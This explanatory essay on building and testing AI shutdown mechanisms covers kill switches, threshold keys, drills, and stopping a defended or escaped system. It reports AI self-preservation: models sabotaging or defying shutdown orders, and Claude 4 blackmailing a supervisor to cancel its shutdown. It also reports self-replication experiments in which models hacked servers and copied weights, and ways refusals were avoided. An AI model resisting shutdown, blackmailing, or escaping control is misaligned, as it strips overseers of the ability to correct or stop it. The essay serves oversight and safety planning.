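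## Building a stop that authorities can use and intruders cannot

Besides knowing which officials may order a halt, Dunmore needs equipment to carry one out. That equipment has to balance the risk of stopping on a forged order against the risk of continuing to run after a genuine one.

### Four ways to stop the machines

The simplest design is a switch that cuts the power. It has to sit between the chips and the backup batteries, because batteries and generators keep a data centre running when the mains supply fails. Placed there, it stops every instance in the building within a second or so, even if the site has lost its network connections. But someone has to be on site to use it, and an intruder who reaches it can use it too. Restarting can also do damage. In May 2017 an engineer mistakenly cut the power to a British Airways data centre, which stranded about 75,000 passengers. The airline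 blamed most of the damage on the uncontrolled return of power.

Dunmore can also revoke keys. If its key server stops releasing the key that decrypts the weights, no new instance can start. Running instances already have their copies, so the server must also send every machine a signed command to halt. This takes seconds on a working network, but the command never arrives if an air raid or an intruder has cut the cables. Many web browsers have a similar weakness, because they accept a certificate when they can't reach the server that lists revoked ones.

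An expiring licence makes a machine stop by default. Dunmore's licence server gives each machine a signed permit with an expiry time, and the machine halts at that time unless a new permit has arrived. The server can therefore stop the system by withholding new permits. An attacker can't keep a machine running past its permit's expiry by cutting the cables, but can stop it without forging anything if the cables stay cut until the permit expires.

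Longer permits cause fewer unwanted halts but can delay a deliberate stop. Suppose Dunmore's link to the licence server fails six times a year, for four hours on average, and that the lengths of the failures follow an exponential distribution (mostly short, with a few long ones). If permits last 24 hours and the server renews them every hour, a machine always has at least 23 hours left when the link fails. The chance that a failure lasts longer than that is *e*^(−23/4), or about 0.3%, so Dunmore would have an unwanted halt about once in 50 years. With 6-hour permits the chance is *e*^(−5/4), or 29%, which means 1.7 unwanted halts a year. But with 24-hour permits a dangerous system could run for a day after the order to stop it. The protected hardware also has to keep its own time, because an intruder who controls the host could otherwise set the clock back.

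Dunmore can combine any of these designs with its threshold key, so that the machines obey a halt order only if enough holders have signed it.

| Design | Time to halt | What an attacker needs to stop the system | If communication fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | About a second, once someone is at the switch | Access to the switch | Staff on site can still stop it |
| Revoking keys and commanding a halt | Seconds | The operator's signing key | Running instances carry on |
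| Lapsing licence | Up to the length of the permit | A way to block renewals | The system stops when the permits expire |
| Threshold key | As long as it takes to reach the holders | Enough holders' shares | The order can't arrive, and running instances carry on |

Dunmore should probably use a signed halt order for speed, 24-hour permits in case the order can't get through, and a guarded power switch in case the software fails. Any one of the three can stop the system, so each added method makes a genuine stop more reliable but also gives attackers another way to stop it. The order must cover every site that could take over the work, as well as the keys to the backups.

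### How many holders must agree

Threshold keys are based on a method for splitting a secret that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Dunmore picks a random curve that passes through 7 where *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*². It gives each of the five holders one point on the curve, at *x* = 1 to 5, where *y* is 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out where it crosses *x* = 0. Two holders can't, because curves through their two points can cross *x* = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret. In newer versions, each holder's device produces part of a signature, so the whole key never exists on one machine where a thief could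 take it.

Suppose an attacker has compromised each of Dunmore's five holders with probability 0.05, and each is unreachable with probability 0.1 when a genuine order arrives, all independently. If three must agree, a forgery succeeds when at least three are compromised:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A genuine stop fails when at least three are unreachable:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

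| Holders who must agree | A forged stop succeeds | A genuine stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three holders gives the lowest total, but the two errors may not be equally bad. If resisting a genuine order does nine times as much harm as obeying a forged one, as in the earlier example, requiring two is better unless attackers attempt more than about 3.4 forgeries per genuine order. Genuine orders to halt a whole system are rare, and a determined attacker can keep trying, so three still looks right for Dunmore.

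A compromised holder can also refuse to sign a genuine order. Counting such refusals raises the failure rate for three holders from 0.86% to 2.4%.

The risk of forgery also grows if nobody replaces the shares. If each holder has a 5% chance each year of losing a share to a thief, each holder's chance over five years is 23%, and the chance that thieves have at least three shares rises to 8%. Dunmore can prevent this by issuing new shares of the same key every year. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so a thief has to start again.

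It is better to let a machine renew the licence, and give the holders the power to stop it, than to make the holders sign every renewal. Requiring their signatures would ensure that the system runs only with their continuing consent, but with daily renewals and a 0.86% chance of missing each one, Dunmore would halt by accident about three times a year.

### When the holders fail together

The five holders' risks of being compromised are unlikely to be independent. They may carry the same model of phone, work for the same company or attend the same conference. Suppose each still has a 5% risk, but 2 percentage points of that come from a single attack that would compromise all five. The chance of forging a stop that requires three holders rises from 0.12% to 2.0%. Requiring all five would leave it at 2.0%, so a higher threshold makes genuine stops harder without protecting against a shared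 attack.

If two of the holders are a married couple who keep their shares in the same safe, a thief who opens it needs only one more share, and the risk of forgery is about 0.73%. Any three holders could also conspire without an outside attacker, for example to stop the system during a pay dispute, though the signatures would show who had done it and Dunmore could restart the system.

Holders can also become unreachable together. If half of each holder's 10% risk comes from events that cut off everyone, such as a mobile network failure, a genuine stop fails 5.1% of the time. A shared safe can have the same effect. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, also splits control of an important signing key among several people. In February 2020 it had to postpone a signing ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open. The lapsing licence helps here, provided the licence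 server stops renewing it after losing contact with the holders for long enough.

An attacker may find it easier to deceive honest holders than to steal their shares. Suppose a forged court order has a 20% chance of convincing any one of them. If they judge it separately, the chance of convincing at least three is 5.8%. If they all read the same letter and discuss it on a group call, that chance may be close to 20%. Each holder should therefore check with the court separately, using a number that Dunmore recorded beforehand.

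Key holders are more independent if they have different employers, use different devices and live in different cities. Spreading them across countries also helps, but could leave no court able to compel enough of them to sign. Restarting the system should require more signatures than stopping it, perhaps four, because an attacker who can do both can bring it back with altered weights.

### The Off-Switch Game

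In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing raised the possibility of keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined whether a rational machine would allow this. They worried that a machine would usually have a reason to disable its off switch, because survival helps with almost any goal.

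In their game, a machine is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The machine aims to do what is best for the human, but doesn't know for certain what that is.

Suppose a machine is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Deferring to a competent human, who allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine gains 6 on average by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision depends on information the machine lacks.

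Forged orders reduce the gain from deferring. If an impostor controls the switch in a share *h* of cases and always stops the machine, deferring is worth 7(1 − *h*). This stays above 1, the value of not deferring, until *h* reaches about 0.86, so the machine should tolerate a lot of fraud. An impostor who stops only the good actions and lets the bad ones through does more harm. Deferring is then worth 7 − 13*h* and stops being worthwhile when *h* reaches about 0.46. The same limit applies to an honest human who makes the wrong decision that often.

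The result depends heavily on how uncertain the machine is. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so an impostor who always stops the machine makes deferring worse once *h* passes 2%. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, and will bypass a human who might make any mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a dangerous AI might consider its operators equally unfit to stop it.

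Critics call a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers to people to learn what they want, so it has no reason to obey once it calculates that they can teach it nothing more. Ryan Carey added in 2018 that the machine can also lose its incentive to obey if a programmer wrongly describes what people might want. In that case, it misinterprets the order to stop and carries on.

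In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out how the machine would behave for any pattern of beliefs and human error. They considered the patterns in the original paper typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops another simplifying assumption, that the human sees everything relevant. If the machine knows that an action is worth +10 but the human thinks it is worth −20, deferring yields 0 because the human would switch the machine off, while acting yields 10. An AI that defends a network at machine speed will often know things that its operator doesn't.

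A further, practical objection is that nobody has shown that ordinary training gives a language model the kind of uncertainty the game assumes. The game is still useful to Dunmore because it shows that a good signature check both keeps out forgers and, by lowering *h*, removes one of the machine's reasons to ignore an order.

### Why willingness to be corrected is hard to specify

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" AI, meaning one that accepts correction. It should

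- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

Giving the machine a score for being switched off doesn't achieve all this. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the machine. It gains by blocking the button if being switched off is worth 0, and by provoking someone to press it if being switched off is worth 12. If its designers set the value at exactly 10, the machine is indifferent to whether anyone can press the button, so it has no reason to repair a broken one or to put one in its successor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 result similarly, saying that the machine was at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

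The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the problem in 2024. He proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers being off will try to get it pressed. Most of the conditions are standard in decision theory. The most disputed is that the agent cares about what happens after it interferes with the button, but not about the interference itself.

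Thorstad argues that the theorem leaves out the request to stop, which is itself evidence that something is wrong. An agent that cares about people may therefore decide that it should be off. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He also disputes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who found that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, but Thorstad thinks training carries over to new cases much better than this assumption implies.

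These are good objections to Thorstad's main target, the claim that shutdown problems will lead to human extinction. Dunmore's inspector has a lower threshold for concern. A system that ignores one genuine order in a hundred is unacceptable in a hospital or a power grid, even if it would never cause a catastrophe.

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. In simple grid worlds, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be neutral in this way while still collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent that can reach more coins by extending a game from two steps to five will do so only about half the time, however many coins are waiting. An operator that wants long jobs finished may not accept that.

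### Whether models resist in practice

The best-known experiments gave models a series of simple tasks and announced a shutdown before they had finished. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged the shutdown to continue. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of trials without an instruction to allow the shutdown. With that instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

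Schlatter and colleagues found that models interfered at rates as high as 97% despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user speaks to it, so an operator would naturally put such a rule there.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about their instructions. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first complied at once only 7% of the time, partly because any delay counted as non-compliance. When warned to allow the shutdown, it complied at once 84% of the time. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the task, it complied in all 1,000 trials, even when told that a newer model would replace it. o3 and o4-mini also complied fully. Gemini often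 suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

Both teams now largely agree that the models were trying to finish their work and had no general wish to survive. They still disagree about how reassuring that is. A commenter on the DeepMind article replied that theorists had predicted exactly this motive, and that developers can't write an explicit instruction against every harmful thing it might lead to. For someone trying to stop a system, the motive matters less than whether it stops, but the results suggest that clear instructions help a great deal.

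These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and gave them no way to check who had sent the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October and let them check a signature before deciding whether to obey. Across three sets of software tasks, the models defied between 0.8% and 3.6% of genuine requests. The table shows the set with the highest rate. Its last two columns come from tests without a signature check. In 32 of those tests, the request had no authority because it was hidden in a file or database the model was reading.

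| Model | Defied a genuine stop, with a check | Defied a genuine stop, no check | Obeyed a planted stop, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

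Without a signature check, the models mostly solved only half of Dunmore's problem, either rejecting planted orders or obeying genuine ones. Qwen never obeyed a planted order but defied nearly half the genuine ones, while Gemini defied few genuine orders but obeyed 81% of the planted ones. With the check available, most models defied genuine orders much less often. Biyani and colleagues don't report how models with the check responded to planted orders, so whether it helps them reject forgeries is unknown.

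Models sometimes defied a request even after confirming that it was genuine, which accounted for 61% of the defiant responses in the tests based on real programmers' sessions. Some models said the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi read one order to stop, which mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, as a reason to hurry.

The rates of defiance also understate how often a stop would fail. Some replies neither stopped nor continued the work, often because they were in the wrong format, and Biyani and colleagues count these separately from defiance. In the set shown in the table, DeepSeek clearly stopped only 71.5% of the time and Fable 5 only 93.9%. An operator should treat anything other than a clear stop as a failure.

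The tests recorded only what the models answered, and no real process was shut down. They covered only programming work and couldn't detect a model that tries to prevent the order from being given. An earlier experiment by Anthropic suggests that this can happen. Thorstad reports that Claude 4, after reading fictional emails, threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Dunmore's key holders should therefore be people whose private correspondence the model can't read.

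No current model is reliable enough to be in charge of its own shutdown. Dunmore can warn an instance so that it can save its work, but should halt the chips a minute later whatever the instance replies. The software that halts the chips has to run on a system where no instance has an account or password.

### Drills

A stop that nobody has used may not work. Since about 2011 Netflix has run a program that switches off its own servers at random, to show that the service survives. Dunmore needs similar practice to show that its service does not survive a lawful stop. This schedule would be a reasonable start:

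| Drill | How often | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a random instance | Daily | Seconds until its chips are idle | It runs for more than two minutes, or its task resumes elsewhere |
| Ask the holders to sign at a random hour | Monthly | How many sign, and how quickly | Fewer than three signatures in 30 minutes |
| Halt one site under a mock court order | Every three months | Time until the last instance stops | Another site takes over the work |
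| Send the holders a forged order | Twice a year | How many check it with the court | Anyone signs it |
| Cut a site's network links | Yearly | When its permits expire | Any instance runs past the expiry time |
| Halt all three sites and restart | Twice a year | Total time, lost work, fingerprints of the restored weights | Anything runs after an hour, or the fingerprints don't match |

Dunmore should also repeat the relevant drill whenever it changes the software involved. It should put the limits in writing beforehand, or staff will be tempted to decide afterwards that 40 minutes was close enough.

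Drills of the whole system are too infrequent to show that its failure rate is low. Even after ten successes in a row, the true rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Dunmore would need 299 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, which would take about 150 years at two drills a year. The daily drills provide evidence much faster, since a year without a failure puts the tested part's failure rate below about 0.8%. But they don't test whether the parts work together, so Dunmore needs both kinds.

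The inspector should choose some of the test dates and shouldn't rely on the operator's display to confirm that the machines have stopped. AI chips draw far less power when idle than when busy, so the inspector can check with a sealed meter on the power supply.

Drills also create risks. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send those phones a correction. Dunmore needs a prepared way to cancel a mistaken halt, and staff who know that a real order may arrive on the day of a drill. An attacker could also record a signed drill order and resend it later, so every order should name the site, carry a serial number that the machines accept only once, and expire within minutes. Dunmore should use the real keys in at least some drills, because drills with test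 keys don't confirm that the real keys work.

The most important drill is halting all three sites for an hour twice a year, and managers will want to postpone it more than any other. It takes up about 0.02% of the year's running time, but customers will object, particularly if hospitals or banks have come to depend on the system. An inspector should record a postponed halt as a failed one, because a real order to stop would meet the same objections.

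## Stopping a defended system when its own stop fails

Suppose a court has ordered Dunmore to halt, the key holders have signed, and the power meters show that the chips are still running. The managers may be refusing to comply, or they may have lost control of the machines to an intruder or to the model itself. Managers who have lost control will give officials the floor plans, the fuel records and a list of the automatic defences, while those who are refusing will withhold these and may restart whatever the officials stop.

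The officials have six main options, from the narrowest to the broadest. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large site.

| Option | What it needs | How long it takes | Whom else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by a provider | A cloud or hosting company that cooperates, and a list of the machines | Minutes to hours | Other customers on the same machines |
| Network isolation | Help from the carriers, and a map of every link | Hours | Users of the system, and neighbours on the same cables |
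| Power cut | Help from the electricity company, and control of fuel deliveries | Days, because generators take over | Anyone on the same part of the grid |
| Raid | A warrant, officers, and engineers who know the building | Hours, after weeks or more of planning | Staff, officers, and customers with data there |
| Coordinated takedown | Police, courts and companies in several countries | Days, after months or years of preparation | Owners of hijacked computers |
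| Physical destruction | Armed forces, and a legal basis for using them | Minutes to days | People nearby, and everyone whose data was there |

### A system in known buildings

If Dunmore rented its machines, the cloud company could switch them off from its own control room. Confidential computing wouldn't prevent this, because it can't keep a machine running without the host's power. But a defiant operator could rent more machines elsewhere under another name. Dunmore owns its buildings, so the officials would have to go to its network carriers and electricity company instead.

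Carriers can disconnect a site quickly if they know which cables serve it, and governments have disconnected whole countries. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to shut down during mass protests, and nearly everyone in the country lost access for about five days. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more.

Isolation stops Dunmore's instances from acting on the outside world, but they keep running inside the building. They should halt when their 24-hour permits expire, unless whoever is in control has disabled the permit check. Officials also have to find every link, including any satellite dish or mobile modem, because even one mobile phone can carry more than the 1 megabit per second that Dunmore normally lets out.

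If the electricity company cuts the supply, the generators take over. Large data centres commonly store enough fuel for one to three days, so officials also have to turn back the fuel trucks. An operator with 48 hours of fuel could make it last about eight days by running only a quarter of the machines. Cutting off the cooling would stop the machines much faster, and officers might reach the outdoor cooling equipment without opening a rack and setting off a tamper switch.

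A raid gets people to the power switch between the batteries and the chips. The CyberBunker raid took about 650 officers for a single site. A raid on one of Dunmore's three sites would warn the other two, so teams have to reach all three at the same time.

Cutting the network first would prevent anyone from moving the instances elsewhere, but some defences erase data when a site loses contact with headquarters. Officials should therefore find an engineer who knows the settings before they touch anything. If the danger is immediate, they may have to accept the loss of evidence.

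### Takedowns across many countries

If the system has spread to computers that Dunmore doesn't own, officials can't find all of it at the three addresses. Police have dealt with something similar in botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. One of the largest was Emotet, which criminals rented out to other gangs as a way into victims' machines. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet appeared to have infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

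Authorities from eight countries took part in the takedown in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Schneier (2021), in *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet*, quotes an account that puts the preparation at over two years. The operation worked roughly as follows:

1. Investigators gained access to the servers that sent instructions to the infected computers. Police took about 700 of these servers offline, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, quoted by WeLiveSecurity (2021).
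2. On servers in their own countries, police replaced Emotet's program with a file of their own.
3. The infected computers downloaded the police file during a routine Emotet update, and the file cut them off from the criminals.
4. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies, and authorities in over 50 other countries, about compromised machines on their networks.

In April the police also made the infected computers uninstall Emotet. Yet the botnet was running again almost ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. It came back partly through another botnet, TrickBot. Companies had taken down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point found that TrickBot was the most common malware again by the following May.

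An escaped AI would be easier to fight than Emotet in one respect. Emotet was a small program that could run on an ordinary office computer, but Dunmore's model needs a rack of AI chips that draws as much power as 100 American homes. Few places have such racks, and their owners would probably notice a stranger using one. Officials could check most of the likely hiding places by asking the large cloud companies to look for unexplained workloads.

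In other respects, stopping a copied model would be harder than stopping Emotet. Emotet's infected computers took instructions from central servers, so police who seized those servers could send their own instructions. A copy of a model carries its own abilities and needs no central server, and it may have no update channel that police could use. If anyone can download the model, deleting every running copy still leaves the weights on thousands of disks.

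### Whether a model could survive outside its host

To survive on its own, a model would have to obtain chips, copy its weights to them, start itself up and stay there undetected. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test parts of this process, and concluded that the five models it evaluated were not yet a credible threat. The models could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and staying on a machine for long.

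According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. By late 2025 the best models were still strongest at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and none had tried to copy itself spontaneously. AISI stressed that its tests were simplified and that a perfect score wouldn't prove a model could copy itself in the real world.

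Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran the first test of the whole process. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server, steal a password, copy a model's weights to the server and start the copy. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models can't access theirs, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B.

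| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
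| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The refusals offer little protection with models that anyone can download, because a user can train the model to stop refusing. Air and colleagues found that they could often avoid refusals just by describing the task as a contest or a safety test.

They also showed that copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and successive copies reached servers in Finland and India. Each server had a different security flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total.

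The researchers built the servers to be easy to attack. Each had suitable chips, one simple flaw, and a password stored where few real websites would keep one. None had a firewall or alarm, and the prompt told the model where to find its target. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding such servers on the internet, which they did not test.

An escaped model spreads if each copy makes more than one new copy before defenders remove it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days, or 240 hours, for companies to detect an intruder. For a rough calculation, suppose each copy lasts that long and tries one machine an hour, a share *f* of those machines are suitable, and a third of the attempts on suitable machines succeed. Each copy then makes 240 × *f* × 0.33 new ones, which is more than one if *f* is above about 1.3%. If defenders removed copies within a day, *f* would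 have to exceed about 13%. Nobody knows the real value of *f*, and a model that could quickly rule out unsuitable machines could spread at a lower value.

Dunmore's model is too large for most of the machines that Qwen3.6-27B could use, and the limit on outgoing data would delay its escape just as it would delay a thief. But smaller models are catching up. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single AI chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In 2026 AISI found that leading open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

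### Physical destruction and RAND's global options

Bombing a data centre stops the instances inside it but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. A government has little reason to bomb a site on its own territory if it can cut the power or send in police. It might bomb the site if armed people held the building, or if the system was about to cause a disaster and nobody could reach the switch. Bombing a data centre in a rival state could also start a war.

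If the system has spread around the world, there may be too many buildings to bomb. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options for this extreme case. Vermeer assumed that the AI was an imminent threat to humanity or the US government, and looked for measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take quickly and alone.

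The first was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse would burn out the electronics running the AI. A weapon must explode below about 100 kilometres to produce the strongest pulse, and the field is then near its peak only over an area about the size of Iceland. Higher explosions affect a larger area, but their pulse is weaker. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

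Even then, many of the machines might survive. Vermeer notes that a windowless building with metal siding, like many data centres, reduces the field tenfold. Nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it. Using it would also wreck power grids that people need to fight the AI, and would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear attack.

The second option was to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thought the United States could attempt in three ways:

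- **Withdraw the routes.** The largest network companies tell the rest of the internet how to reach their networks. If they all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- **Disable the address book.** The domain name system turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
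- **Disconnect the cables.** The internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Vermeer found that disabling the internet's address book was the most feasible of the three methods for the United States. But all three would only contain the AI, and people would then have to track down the copies without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose their connections too.

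The third option was to use other AI against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of it and delete them. Vermeer thought these were more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to the rogue AI, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too. The hunter would have the advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

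The options can also interfere with each other. A hunter needs a network to reach its target, so Vermeer suggests sending it first and then shutting down the internet to stop any surviving copies of the target from spreading. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and plan with other countries in advance.

This bleak result doesn't apply to Dunmore while its system is confined to three known sites. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and says targeted options would probably be better where officials can identify the targets. His findings are a strong reason to use those measures before the system can spread.

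### When people depend on the system

Officials may be able to stop the system and still decide not to. *Can't we just unplug it?* compares a widely used AI to a bank that is too big to fail. Stopping it damages other things people value, which makes it a worse choice and gives the owners of those things a reason to fight the decision.

Suppose halting Dunmore would cost its customers $50 million a day, and officials fear that leaving it on for another day could cause a $1 billion disaster. Counting only money, they should halt it if they put the chance of disaster above 5%. If the hospitals and banks among those customers had backup arrangements that cut the cost to $10 million, the threshold would fall to 1%. Officials who put the chance at 3% would therefore halt Dunmore only if the backups were in place.

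Backup arrangements therefore make a stop more likely to happen, although people don't usually count them as part of the stopping mechanism. A hospital could practise using paper procedures, and a bank could keep an older program that handles basic payments. Dunmore's contracts could require its most important customers to show once a year that they can manage without the system for a week. Few customers will want to pay for this, and those that depend most on the system will find it hardest to do.

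Emotional dependence may cause trouble sooner. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts as much resistance from people's attachment to AI systems, and from misplaced concern for the systems' welfare, as from economic need. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so every day. AISI also found that whenever the companion app CharacterAI failed, complaints rose sharply in an online forum for its users, some of whom described withdrawal symptoms. A politician who ordered a stop could expect many angry complaints, though complaints during an outage don't show that people would resist a lawful stop.

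The same problem exists for whole economies. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, says that slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could badly hurt an already fragile world economy, and quotes experts who doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A government rarely needs to turn them all off, though. Hospitals could switch to another company's model while Dunmore's was down, if that company had spare machines and its model didn't share the fault.

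### Government plans and exercises

China added AI to its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish whose orders a substation engineer should follow during an incident.

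The US government held its first exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran it, published a guide in January 2025 on sharing information about such incidents. Participants practised communication between organisations, which any emergency needs, but stopping a system whose operator has lost control would take much more.

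*Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, describes four exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what was happening and recommend a response. Such exercises can reveal confusion among decision-makers, but not whether technicians could carry out the decision.

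AI companies are planning too, but the planning Axios describes is mainly about educating members of Congress, which will not help much during an emergency. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios and that it does not regard them as inevitable.

Several groups have asked governments to do more. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could detect and respond to threats that include loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for better protection for model weights and stronger safety cultures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Gruetzemacher wants immediate investment in making society harder for an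 AI to attack, because no response will work after an incident of the second kind.

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would declare an AI incident an international emergency, and who would speak to the public when false messages were flooding their feeds. Officials also need answers to more mundane questions. A usable plan for Dunmore would include:

- the official who can declare the emergency, and a deputy
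- people to call at any hour at each site's carriers, electricity company and fuel suppliers
- floor plans and a list of the automatic defences, kept off Dunmore's machines
- the order in which to cut the network, cooling and power
- the hospitals and other customers to warn first, and what each will use instead
- radios or phones that work without the internet
- draft requests to the courts and police of every country with a site.

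Much of this would fit in a folder, but it goes out of date whenever Dunmore changes a supplier or installs a new generator. Officials should test it at least once a year on a real site. They could do this during one of Dunmore's regular full halts, with the company's staff standing aside while the officials try to stop the machines from outside.

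## Protecting and stopping an uploaded person

When Dunmore halts all three sites for an hour, its customers lose some service. If one of the sites were running an uploaded person, the halt would also interrupt their life, and a mistake during the restart might end it. Most of the protections for a model would also work for a person, but some, such as erasing a captured machine, would be much harder to justify.

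### How far off emulation is

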